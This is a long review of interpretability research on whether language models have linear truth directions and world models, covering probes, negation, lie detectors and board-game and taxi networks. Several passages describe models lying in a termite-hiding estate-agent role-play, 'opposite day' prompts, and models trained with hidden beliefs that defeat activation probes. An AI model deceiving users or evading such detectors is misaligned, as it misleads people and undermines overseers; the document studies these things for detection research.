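It is easier to test whether the direction tracks common belief, because many misconceptions are well documented. One could fit a probe to uncontroversial statements and then apply it to popular myths that the model labels false when prompted.

### Truth and belief

A direction that tracks the model's beliefs may not track truth, because the model can be wrong. If Llama-2 had absorbed the myth about the brain, a direction for its beliefs should put the myth on the "true" side, even though the myth is false. A probe's mistakes therefore count against the belief reading only when the model's own beliefs are correct.

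Levinstein and Herrmann borrow three conditions from Harding for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern for its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. They illustrate the second condition with an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The investor can forecast prices very well by reversing the uncle's advice, but these forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys stocks based on his own predictions.

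The work on Llama-2 meets the first condition well and the second fairly well, though only for the labels "TRUE" and "FALSE". It provides almost no evidence on the third. Marks and Tegmark chose statements that the models very likely understood, which is sensible for finding a direction but leaves few cases where the model is mistaken.

A probe's output also doesn't measure how confident the model is. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), Burns and colleagues' method for training a probe without labels, favors extreme outputs. For a statement and its negation, outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001, whatever the model's actual uncertainty. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest testing whether a probe measures confidence by using prompts that specify the chances. If the prompt describes drawing a ball from an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, a probe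 that measures confidence should give "The ball drawn is purple" a value of 0.4.

Levinstein and Herrmann don't conclude that language models have no beliefs. They argue that keeping track of what is true may help a model predict text, just as an investor who cares only about profit may still need accurate beliefs to make one. This is their reply to critics who had argued that a system trained only to predict the next word can't be sensitive to truth. They regard whether models do keep track of truth as largely an empirical question.

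### Probes that find Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy CCS's consistency requirement. CCS had seemed to avoid the labelling problem because few features besides truth were expected to meet that requirement.

The proof takes one line. Let h be 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, for instance according to whether the question has an odd number of letters. Set the probe's output to h for the answer "yes" and to 1 − h for the answer "no". The CCS loss is then

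[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

which is the lowest possible value. The theorem doesn't say that a linear probe can compute every such feature, or that training would find it. It does mean that when CCS finds truth, the consistency requirement can't be the whole reason.

Farquhar and colleagues then showed that this happens in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, movie reviews, each followed by a claim that it was positive or negative. CCS and two other unsupervised methods recovered the sentiment of the reviews well. When the researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

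In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert on movie reviews, and gave her opinion, again chosen at random, of each review. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With an instruction-tuned model, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion emphatically. In a third experiment, the prompt described only Alice's general views on how to classify a text, and nearly half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the affected texts.

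These results are evidence against the unsupervised method, not against a truth direction. Plots of Chinchilla's activations still showed the review's sentiment as a smaller split within each of the two groups formed by Alice's opinion, but an unsupervised method picks up whatever varies most. Marks and Tegmark rely mainly on labelled data, and their CCS probes worked because their pairs of statements differed in little besides truth and the word "not". But they fitted their labelled probes to text without a character like Alice giving an opinion, so the experiments don't show whether those probes would follow the facts or the opinion of someone in the prompt.

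### Two directions instead of one

The best evidence against the earlier truth probes was that they failed on negated statements. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, traced this kind of failure to a second direction. They used statements on six topics, including cities, chemical elements and inventors, and modelled each activation as

a = μ + τt_G + τpt_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true for both plain and negated statements. The vector t_P points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones.

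Suppose t_G = (1, 0), t_P = (0, 2) and μ = (0, 0). If a probe's weights are the average true activation minus the average false one, fitting it only to plain statements gives weights proportional to t_G + t_P, or (1, 2). If the training set has equal numbers of plain and negated statements, t_P cancels and the weights are proportional to (1, 0).

| Statement | Activation | Probe fitted to plain statements | Probe fitted to both |
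|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The first probe classifies every plain statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly, although the activations contain a truth direction that works for all four. As with truth and association, the outcome depends on which vector is longer. The probe swaps true and false for negated statements when t_P is longer, and can't tell true ones from false ones when the two vectors have equal length.

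The second number in the example is positive whenever the sentence names Paris and France together, with or without "not". This is what Marks and Tegmark meant by close association. Bürger and colleagues call t_P a truth direction, but on these statements it behaves just as a direction for close association would. Number comparisons fit this reading. True and false comparisons separate only along t_G, and fifty-one is no more closely associated with sixty-two in a true comparison than in a false one.

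The example also suggests why adding negated statements had helped Levinstein and Herrmann so little. They added 550 of them to roughly 16,000 plain ones. With so few, a probe based on averages would still have 93% of the original weight on t_P, and in the example it would still get every negated statement wrong. (Their probe was a small neural network, so the calculation is only a guide.)

Bürger and colleagues tested the two directions at layer 12 of the chat version of Llama-3-8B, leaving one topic out of the fit each time. The general direction classified both plain and negated statements well, while the other did well on plain statements but misclassified nearly all the negated ones. Bürger and colleagues found the same structure in Gemma-7B and the chat version of Llama-2-13B.

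Two directions don't capture everything, however. Bürger and colleagues averaged the activations for true and false statements on each topic, and the top two principal components accounted for a little over 60% of the variation in those averages. After they removed both directions, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, which suggests that each topic has its own features that correlate with truth. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model. A single axis scored 0.938 on AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one. A probe that could use the whole activation scored 0.989.

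The two-direction picture also depends on the layer. Since t_P and t_G are about equally strong at layer 12 in a closely related model and t_G dominates later, Poulis and colleagues call the two-dimensional structure a transitional stage, not a universal property of truth directions. Their account fits the finding that a probe for plain statements reverses negated ones in early layers, and Bürger and colleagues' finding that at layer 12 it doesn't separate true negated statements from false ones. It doesn't explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed in the last nine layers of LLaMA 30b, where one would expect t_G to dominate.

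Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, fitted a new probe to negated versions of the statements. In Llama 3.1 8B, it separated true from false as well as the original probe had on plain statements. This shows that the original probe failed on negated statements because it used the wrong direction, and that the model's activations still distinguished true from false.

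### Lies about termites

Bürger and colleagues also built a lie detector that combines the general direction with a correction for negation and for the length of the statement. It was 94% accurate on topics it had not been fitted on, about the same as logistic regression. Its accuracy fell to 75% on statements joined by "and" or "or", compared with 70% for logistic regression.

One test used role-playing scenarios in which the model had a reason to lie but no instruction to do so. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent who badly needs to sell a house with hidden termites, and a buyer asks about bugs. One of the researchers sorted the replies by hand and kept 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful ones. The detector classified about 95% of them correctly, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS.

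This is evidence against the common-belief reading, at least for this model. People have no common belief about whether an imaginary house has termites, yet the detector, fitted to statements about cities and chemical elements, detected that "no bugs" was a lie. The house exists only in the prompt, so the "truth" the detector responds to must be the reply's agreement with the text before it, or with what the model has inferred from that text.

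### When a probe fails on a new task

If a truth probe fails on new statements, the model may lack information about whether they are true, or it may encode that information along a different direction. Training a second probe on the new statements helps to tell these apart. If the second probe succeeds, the information is present but the first probe's direction doesn't capture it. If the second probe also fails, the model may lack the information, although it could also encode it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

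Poulis and colleagues ran both comparisons on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They made the statements harder in steps. The statements about cities went from "The city of Paris is in France" to claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", and the arithmetic went from 37 + 15 = 52 to (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. The table gives AUC scores, where 0.5 is chance and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

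| New statements | Probe fitted to other statements | Fresh probe |
|---|---|---|
| Negated city statements, layers 4 to 10 | About 0, from plain city statements | High |
| Counting among five cities, layer 25 | 0.57, from counting among two | 0.82 |
| Arithmetic with three operations, layer 25 | Below 0.65, from two operations | 0.59 when the prompt asks if the sum is correct |

The failure on three-step arithmetic is weak evidence about truth directions. A model of this size has to do the whole calculation while reading the sentence, and the false answers are off by ten at most. Even a newly trained probe does barely better than chance, so the most likely explanation is that the model hasn't worked out the answer.

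When the task is counting among five cities, a newly fitted probe recovers a good deal of information about whether the count is right, but a probe fitted to an easier version of the task recovers almost none. This is evidence against a single direction for every kind of true statement. The evidence would be stronger if Poulis and colleagues had also asked the model for its answers, which they left to future work. They also acknowledge that the longer statements may differ from the short ones in other ways.

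Other results in the same study support a shared direction. At layer 25, a probe fitted only to single sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 reached an average AUC of 0.96 on plain, negated and combined statements about cities. This resembles the transfer from number comparisons to Spanish translations in Llama-2. The result is hard to explain by common belief or close association, since few people have ever considered whether 37 + 15 is 52.

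Azizian and colleagues drew a stronger negative conclusion in the title of their 2025 paper, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. Haller and colleagues cite it among several studies in which probes fitted to one task fail on others. Poulis and colleagues place it with research on a different question, whether a model's own answers are correct. A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly can use signs of difficulty or confidence, and there is no reason for these to look the same in arithmetic as in geography. The directions for correct answers could therefore be orthogonal across tasks even if true statements share a common direction.

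The choice of training data can also make a direction look less general than it is. According to Poulis and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found that probes fitted to a single task did not transfer, but probes fitted to more than 40 varied datasets transferred better. The negation example suggests a possible reason.

### Asking the model to judge

Marks and Tegmark fitted their probes to bare statements. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with prompts that put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts about cities, the truth directions from the two kinds of prompt were almost at right angles, and at some layers a probe fitted to bare statements did much worse on the question prompts. Directions from differently worded questions were closely aligned.

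The model has learned that Paris is in France, so ignorance can't explain the change. But the probe also moves, from the full stop at the end of the bare statement to the colon after "Answer" in the question, where the model is about to produce its reply. In Llama-2, the activations at that colon hold the answer itself. To check whether the colon was responsible, Poulis and colleagues replaced it with a full stop and got consistent results, but that full stop still comes after "Answer". A better test would probe the full stop at the end of the statement, with and without the question in front of it.

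Including a question in the prompt also improved transfer in some cases. Probes fitted to sums with two operations reached an average AUC of 0.96 on the simple city statements when the prompts asked for a judgment, but transferred only weakly when they didn't. The model may represent truth more uniformly when the task requires judging it.

### Typos, Yoda and translation

Haller and colleagues tested whether the separation between true and false depends on familiar wording. They used ten models from four families and four sets of statements or question-and-answer pairs. They changed the wording but kept the content by adding typos and stray punctuation, rearranging sentences into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and translating them into French and Spanish. They also negated the sentences, which reverses their truth value. They fitted a new probe to each version, so a low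 score can't be the result of using a probe fitted to other text.

To measure how unfamiliar a version was, they used perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text improbable. They then fitted a line to the probe's AUC against perplexity. For Llama 3.1 8B on simple true/false statements, AUC started at 0.96 or more, and the slope was −0.43 for a linear probe and −0.46 for a neural network. It was −0.64 when they asked the model directly, with six worked examples, whether the statement was true. Other models and datasets also showed a decline. (Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardized, but some are as steep as −1.76, and a fully standardized slope with one predictor can't go below −1. The signs are more informative than the sizes.)

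The experiment shows that the model separates truth from falsehood less well when the wording is strange. It doesn't show that the truth direction tracks familiar wording, because a true and a false sentence with the same kind of typos are about equally unfamiliar, and a direction that tracked familiarity wouldn't separate them. The 8-billion-parameter model's direct answers got worse at least as fast as the probes did, which suggests that the model had trouble understanding the sentences rather than that the truth direction had stopped working.

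Haller and colleagues tried to rule out ignorance as the cause by repeating the test on exam questions that the model had answered correctly. The decline was about as steep, at −0.67 against −0.53 for all the questions. But the model had answered those questions in their original wording, and it might not have been able to answer them with typos or in Yoda's word order.

The 70-billion-parameter model is a harder case for defenders of a truth direction. Its direct answers degraded slightly less than those of the smaller models, but the separation between true and false statements in its activations collapsed much faster. The model could apparently still classify statements that the probe couldn't. The information might be elsewhere, since the largest Llama-2 model doesn't always collect it at the end of a statement. It might also appear only in response to a question, which the direct test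 included and the probe's input didn't.

One of the four datasets, TruthfulQA, consists of questions designed to catch common misconceptions. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B separated its true and false answers well above chance in their original wording, with an AUC of at least 0.75. But Haller and colleagues fitted the probes to the misconceptions themselves, so a probe for common belief could do well with its sign reversed. The result therefore doesn't provide the test of common belief that Marks and Tegmark's data lacked.

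A yes-or-no probe is also weak on statements the model has no information about, because it must label them true or false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue that existing probes rely on flawed assumptions, and propose one that sorts statements into more than two classes.

### A direction that changes during a conversation

The strongest challenge to a fixed truth direction comes from conversations. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, worked with Gemma 3 27B, a Google model trained for chat. They gave it yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", supplied each of the two answers in turn, and read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". A logistic regression then found a direction that separated factual answers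 from non-factual ones. They summarized the separation with a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where φ is the probe's reading, q is a question, a⁺ is its factual answer and a⁻ its non-factual one. If the readings for one question are 3 and −2, it adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes them to −1 and 2, it contributes −3, and the probe now rates the wrong answer as the factual one.

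In a preliminary test, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and to answer everything with the opposite of the truth. After a few examples the margin turned negative, even for science questions that hadn't come up. The direction had apparently tracked which answer the model was supposed to give. So they fitted a new direction to examples from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, which forced it to follow the facts in both.

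This sturdier direction also flipped, but only for some questions. The researchers replayed one conversation in which a chatbot starts discussing its own consciousness, and another in which it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Readings for questions on the conversation's topic reversed, so the probe rated the non-factual answers as factual, while readings for basic science questions stayed roughly the same. The same happened when Gemma itself held the conversation about consciousness. When a script had two models argue over whether they were conscious, the readings flipped back and forth as the speaker changed.

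Whether a language model is conscious has no agreed answer, so the question is a poor test of factual knowledge. The conversation about chakras matters more. Before that conversation began, the model had the factual answers on the correct side of the truth direction, so ignorance can't explain the change. These failures count against the claim that the direction tracks truth about the world regardless of context.

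These results fit better with a direction that tracks what is true according to the text so far, or according to the character whose words the model is predicting. The termite example also suggested this, and it is roughly what we would expect if Ravfogel and colleagues are right that models separate true from false because true statements tend to appear with other true statements. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect than a conversation, so strange claims in the prompt aren't enough by themselves. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a role that the conversation cues.

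The result may not carry over fully to Llama-2. Gemma 3 was trained extensively to play an assistant, and the probe read answers in the assistant's own voice, whereas Marks and Tegmark used third-person statements with no preceding conversation. But context also mattered in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025), which found that truth directions transfer well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly to other formats.

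A lie detector has to work when a model says something it doesn't believe, but researchers rarely know what a model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) therefore trained 13 models to have hidden beliefs and confirmed those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Across 31 models, when prompts had led the model to lie, four kinds of detector, two of them activation probes, worked better on more capable models. On the 13 models with hidden beliefs, both probes did much worse, as did a detector based on output probabilities. Only a judge that read the model's reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, and it had an advantage because Cooney had used that reasoning to select the beliefs. Since these models said things they didn't believe, the probes' failures count as evidence against using them to detect belief.

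## What would count as a world model

Part of the dispute about Llama-2 is over what "world model" means, and Gurnee and Tegmark changed their own use of the term between versions of their paper. In their October 2023 abstract, they considered whether language models learn an enormous collection of superficial statistics or a coherent model of the process that generates the data, "a world model". They concluded in favor of the world model and ended the abstract with the phrase "literal world models".

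In a later version, Gurnee and Tegmark still contrasted superficial statistics with a world model, but they called their evidence "preliminary" and claimed only the "basic ingredients" of a world model. The published abstract instead contrasts superficial statistics with "more coherent and grounded representations that reflect the real world", whose existence is much easier to establish. Word vectors that place Italy between Finland and Kenya arguably reflect the real world, but few people would call them a model of the process that produces text.

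Gurnee and Tegmark's published paper makes a weaker claim than their earlier version, with slightly better evidence. In the earlier version, they inferred from the existence of space and time neurons that Llama-2 uses them. The published paper adds experiments that change these neurons. Its text isn't fully consistent, though. In the introduction, they concede that the representations "do not constitute a dynamic causal world model in their own right", but in the caption of the map they still call it a world model.

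### A mirror, a simulator or a basis for inference

In the weakest sense, a world model is an internal state that mirrors the state of the world. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) defend a version of this sense that deliberately leaves out any ability to predict what an action would do. Gurnee and Tegmark's published claim also concerns world models in this weak sense.

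Researchers in reinforcement learning usually use the term in a stronger sense, to mean a simulator that predicts how the world will change in response to an action. A system can then plan by trying out actions internally. Li and colleagues cite David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2018 work and Yann LeCun's proposals for autonomous agents as examples. They also mention the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality to anticipate events. Ha and Schmidhuber built the world model into their system as a component, so nobody has to search for it.

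Probes for latitude or year of death can't show that Llama-2 has a simulator, because these facts are fixed. Oulu is at 65 degrees north regardless of what anyone does, and a model could represent every latitude on Earth perfectly without being able to predict any events.

A third group wants a structure that the system can use to reach new conclusions. Yildirim and Paul (2024) require a world model to preserve the structure of real things and processes and to enable accurate planning and successful action (quoted in Williams, 2025, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*). Marcus and Davis make similar demands. Marcus wants a model that can be reused in navigation or robotics, and Davis wants the map to determine the distances Llama-2 gives.

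Gurnee and Tegmark report some evidence against Llama-2 having a world model in this last sense. In preliminary experiments, the Llama-2 models had trouble with basic questions about spatial and temporal relations unless they reasoned in several steps. Gurnee and Tegmark mention this as an obstacle to causal experiments, but it also suggests that whatever map the models have doesn't readily support new inferences.

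A printed atlas is a world model only in the first sense. It represents the world very well, but it doesn't simulate anything, and someone has to read it to draw new conclusions. Someone who thinks of Llama-2's coordinates as an atlas can call them a world model in this sense and still agree with Marcus about everything else.

### A definition that experiments can test

Li and colleagues turn the weakest sense into a set of conditions that a researcher can check. They divide a network into an early part, f₁, and a late part, f₂, and look at the internal state between them. For Llama-2 and the names of places, the pieces would be:

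| Part of the definition | For Llama-2 and places |
|---|---|
| World, W | The Earth, its places and the people who write about them |
| Observation, α | Writing down a place's name |
| Input, X | The tokens of the name |
| Internal state, Z | The activations at the layer the probe reads |
| Output, Y | Scores for the possible next tokens |
| Readout, g | The linear probe |
| Model, M | Latitude and longitude |
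| Modelling function, φ | Looking the place up in an atlas |

The internal state contains a world model if two routes from the world to M agree:

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

For Oulu, φ gives the latitude, 65 degrees north, directly from an atlas. The other route is to write down the name, run it through the first layers of Llama-2 and apply the probe, which should also give about 65. Li and colleagues accept approximate agreement, since few networks compute anything perfectly, but they set no threshold for how close it must be.

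Both φ and g have to be simple. Otherwise, g could be a complicated program that recognizes "Oulu" and looks up the latitude itself, and almost any network would qualify. "Simple" usually means linear for g, but for φ, which starts from the world, it often just means that a person can understand it.

Llama-2's coordinates easily meet this definition on its own. The toy model with one feature each for Finland, Italy and Kenya would too, and would do so perfectly if M were the country instead of the latitude. The critics' explanation, that Llama-2 stores group membership, therefore also describes a world model, though a coarser one. Under this definition, the dispute is about which world model Llama-2 has.

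Li and colleagues know that their basic definition lets in trivial cases, and they add three conditions to exclude them.

### Is it learned?

A world model is "learned" if no equally simple function of the input would give the same result. If one would, the network may only have passed on what was already in its data. Li and colleagues' main cautionary example is word co-occurrence, which already contains a rough linear model of geography. They write that "more work would be needed" before anyone could say that the geographic model Gurnee and Tegmark found was learned.

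Whether the coordinates count as learned depends on what one counts as the input. When Llama-2 processes a place name, its input is a few tokens, not a table of co-occurrences. A linear function of the tokens would assign each one a fixed number of degrees and add these up. York is at about 54 degrees north and New York at 41, so "New" would have to contribute −13. But the Danish island of Zealand is at about 55 degrees north and New Zealand at 41 south, which would require −96, so no fixed value for "New" fits both pairs. Llama-2's later layers also predict location better than its averaged input embeddings do. On this reading, the coordinates are therefore learned, and probably the dates as well.

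If the input includes the statistics of the training text, Llama-2 should be compared with word vectors. The case for a world model is still fairly strong for coordinates, because Llama-2 locates a typical place much more accurately than fixed vectors for Wikipedia articles do. It is weak for dates of death, which the same kind of vector predicts about as well as Llama-2-7B.

Of space, time and truth, the case for a learned representation is clearest for truth. Paris and Tokyo can each be said to be in France or in Japan, which gives two true statements and two false ones. The two pairs contain exactly the same words, so no weighted sum of the words can score both true statements above both false ones. A linear probe that does so must be using something the network computed by combining the city with the country.

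When the activations contain many more numbers than the input, Li and colleagues suggest another check, which is to randomly transform the input to the same size as the activations and fit the same kind of probe to the result. An untrained copy of the network could provide the random transformation. Gurnee and Tegmark don't report this control for Llama-2, although it would have been an easy way to address the argument that random features can support good linear readouts.

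### Is it emergent?

Li and colleagues call a world model emergent if the network's output doesn't already contain it in an equally simple form. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative has to represent sentiment, so finding sentiment inside it is unsurprising. This sense of "emergent" is unrelated to the one used for abilities that appear suddenly in larger models.

Nobody trained Llama-2 to output latitudes, dates or truth values, so all three seem to meet the intent of this condition. The exception is the experiment on Spanish translations, where the prompt asked for a "TRUE" or "FALSE" label, so the output was the truth value, or the model's estimate of it. This experiment provides the best causal evidence about truth in Llama-2, but some internal signal for truth was bound to exist given the task. It is more surprising that true and false statements are separated inside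 the model when the prompt doesn't ask for a label.

Taken literally, though, the condition is very hard for any language model to meet. The scores y for Llama-2's 32,000 possible next tokens are a linear function of the rescaled final activation h, which has only 4,096 numbers in the smallest model:

y = Uh

If the columns of U are linearly independent, one can recover the final-layer activation h from the output scores y, because h = (UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀy. Any linear probe wᵀh on that layer is then a weighted sum of the scores. So if a linear probe can read latitude from the final layer, one can also read it from the output, and latitude isn't emergent by the strict test. Li and colleagues' condition works better for networks with small outputs than for language models, unless one restricts the allowed functions of the output much more tightly.

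### Is it causal?

Li and colleagues distinguish a stronger and a weaker kind of causal world model. The stronger kind, which is causally complete, determines the network's whole output, so anyone who knew its state could predict what the network would do. They think this is possible for a network that does modular arithmetic but unlikely for ChatGPT.

The weaker kind has to determine only some chosen aspect of the output. One example is a network that Alec Radford and others trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote negative text when the researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The neuron controlled the tone of the text, though it didn't determine which character came next.

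Truth comes closest to this standard in Llama-2 if the chosen aspect of the output is the "TRUE" or "FALSE" label, since shifting activations along the truth direction largely reverses the label. For dates, the chosen aspect could be the year the model states. Edits move that year in the right order but by erratic amounts, so M predicts the output only roughly. For coordinates, the distances or directions between cities would be a good choice, but nobody seems to have shown that edits to Llama-2's coordinates change these consistently.

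The definition also allows for a "local" world model, which works only for some inputs. Li and colleagues suspect this is the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system. A truth direction that works for plain statements about cities but reverses during a conversation about chakras could still be a local world model. Researchers would then have to specify in advance which inputs the model covers, because otherwise they could dismiss any failure as outside its range.

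### A board inside the network

Networks trained on board games satisfy these conditions much better than Llama-2 does. In 2022 Kenneth Li, Viégas, Wattenberg and others trained a transformer on transcripts of Othello, where players turn over each other's discs by trapping them between their own. The transcripts list the squares the players chose, without the rules or a picture of the board.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses this network as evidence against the view that such systems just look up memorized patterns. At its best, it chose legal moves 99.99% of the time. Its developers retrained it without a quarter of the game tree, so it never saw many of the possible positions. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time when tested on ordinary games.

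Li and colleagues require more than high accuracy before they credit a system with a world model. They point out that a table could list the correct next board after every sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe, but calling it a model of the game would be no use. More importantly, the researchers in the 2022 study could read the state of the board from the Othello network's activations and then change it. When they edited the activations to turn over a disc, the network's predictions shifted towards the moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce.

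This is stronger evidence than reversing a "TRUE" label. The edit changes one disc, but it also affects which moves are legal at other squares. The researchers didn't include those effects in the edit, so the network must have worked them out from the altered board. The equivalent for Llama-2 would be to move Oulu south and see its distance to Helsinki shrink.

Li and colleagues cite follow-up studies that found even this network uses a variety of brittle heuristics in addition to its representation of the board. They conclude that a world model may explain only part of what a system does.

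Othello is also a simpler case than geography. The moves completely determine the state of a 64-square board, and the network has nothing else to learn. Llama-2 has to store geographic facts during training, along with everything else that helps it predict text.

### Two verdicts on a network that drives taxis

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) judges a neural network entirely by its outputs. It covers worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as board games and street networks. A network has recovered such a world if, from every state, it can produce all the valid sequences of moves and no others.

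Checking whether single moves are valid is a poor way to test for a world model. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect 4 with 1,000 rows and seven columns, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, would still make a valid move in more than 99% of states, because a move is invalid only when the chosen column is full.

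Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer sequences. If two taxis reach the same corner by different streets and have the same destination, the same directions are valid for both from then on. A network with a map should accept the same continuations after either route. They call this measure sequence compression. Their other measure, sequence distinction, checks whether the network can tell two different states apart by finding the continuations valid for only one of them.

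Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan, which in their data has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The networks chose a valid turn almost every time and usually found the shortest route. Their internal states seemed to encode the taxi's current location. But the networks did badly on the new measures. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' outputs, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. Forcing the taxis to make detours badly damaged the networks' route planning.

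In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the network trained on random walks. They attributed its errors to a position signal that weakened later in the ride, not to a bad map. In 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection, they could always read the correct intersection from the network's state after both routes, including in 94 pairs that had failed the compression test.

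Strengthening the position signal partly reduced the failures on Vafa's tests. The rate of successful detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691, where 1 is perfect. The remaining failures may have other causes.

Beckmann and colleagues' results also support Vafa's conclusion about the networks trained on efficient routes. They could decode 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy in the random-walk network, but only 12.7% in a network trained on shortest paths and 17.1% in one trained on slightly varied shortest paths. Those two networks completed almost no detours. Random walks include many more of the moves a taxi could make than shortest routes do. Training data may matter in the same way for Othello, where a network trained on synthetic games recovered the rules by Vafa's standard.

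The study includes an almost exact counterpart of the Llama-2 experiment. Beckmann and colleagues fitted a linear probe for latitude and longitude to the directions for 80% of the intersections and tested it on the rest. R² was 0.988 for both coordinates, compared with 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude on a random network of the same design.

The random network had learned nothing, yet a probe on it accounted for about half the variance, perhaps because rides through neighboring intersections tend to share starting points and destinations. This is a good reason to run the same control on Llama-2. Still, training reduced the unexplained variance about fortyfold, so the control doesn't fully account for the trained network's score.

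Beckmann and colleagues say they haven't shown that the network uses these coordinates. Their causal evidence concerns the representations of individual intersections and of the direction to the destination. When they changed the taxi's encoded position in 200 situations, the network chose the right move for the new position in 93.0% of them. It chose that move in 8.0% of cases when they inserted randomly chosen intersections instead, and never when they made no edit.

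The best-supported map in any of these networks consists of labelled points and the streets between them. Latitude and longitude are easy to read from it, but they may be a by-product. The network's representations of intersections also group more by which moves are legal there than by location in the city, presumably because the network has to predict legal moves. Llama-2 may likewise organize places by whatever helps it predict text, such as their countries. A probe for coordinates could then miss the structure the model relies on, whether or not that structure counts as a map.

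### Representation, use and error

Philosophers have argued about a similar question for decades, because many things correspond to the world without representing it. On some theories, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that on such a theory, nothing in particular prevents a language model from representing the world. A good probe would then mostly settle whether a model does so.

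Williams argues that a structure in a system represents something only if the system's processing is sensitive to the structure and the system succeeds at its task because the structure matches the thing represented. A match alone isn't enough, because matches are easy to find. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a faraway galaxy, but that wouldn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

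The last requirement is hard to apply to Llama-2 because word statistics also match the world. The model's internal map might help it only by matching the way people write about places, and match the places themselves as a side effect. To separate these possibilities, Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and few people hear about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" would fail at naming the capital but succeed at predicting what people write.

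Williams proposes to determine a model's task from what its training rewarded. Next-token training rewards probable text, whether or not it is true, while later training on human preferences can reward correct answers. Gurnee and Tegmark used the base Llama-2 models, which had only next-token training. By this reasoning, the case that the coordinates in these models are about the Earth is weaker than it would be for the same coordinates in a chat model.

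That seems too strict, since a model rewarded only for prediction might predict well because it has the facts right, as Levinstein and Herrmann argue. Williams accepts that even systems that deal only in text could have real-world content.

The other common requirement is that a representation must be able to be wrong. Harding includes this requirement in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* because representations should help explain a system's failures as well as its successes. A state misrepresents its input when it makes the rest of the system treat the input as something it isn't. In the taxi network, for example, when the signal for the wrong intersection becomes the strongest, the network can choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but impossible at the taxi's real one.

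Yetman rejects misrepresentation as a requirement because a representation's accuracy does not determine whether the behavior it guides succeeds. Someone who drives only on highways can get around Toronto with a map that gets every side street wrong, while someone who reads an accurate map with the compass reversed will get lost. Yetman instead requires that the information play a causal role in behavior that still succeeds when conditions change. Yetman also objects to Harding defining representation relative to a single task, because a map should help with many different journeys.

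On Yetman's view, errors are still useful evidence. An observer could predict from the map how the driver with the reversed compass would get lost. Davis's distance test applies the same idea to Llama-2. Llama-2-70B's known errors about directions are also predictable, but more from the positions of states and countries than from the coordinates of cities.
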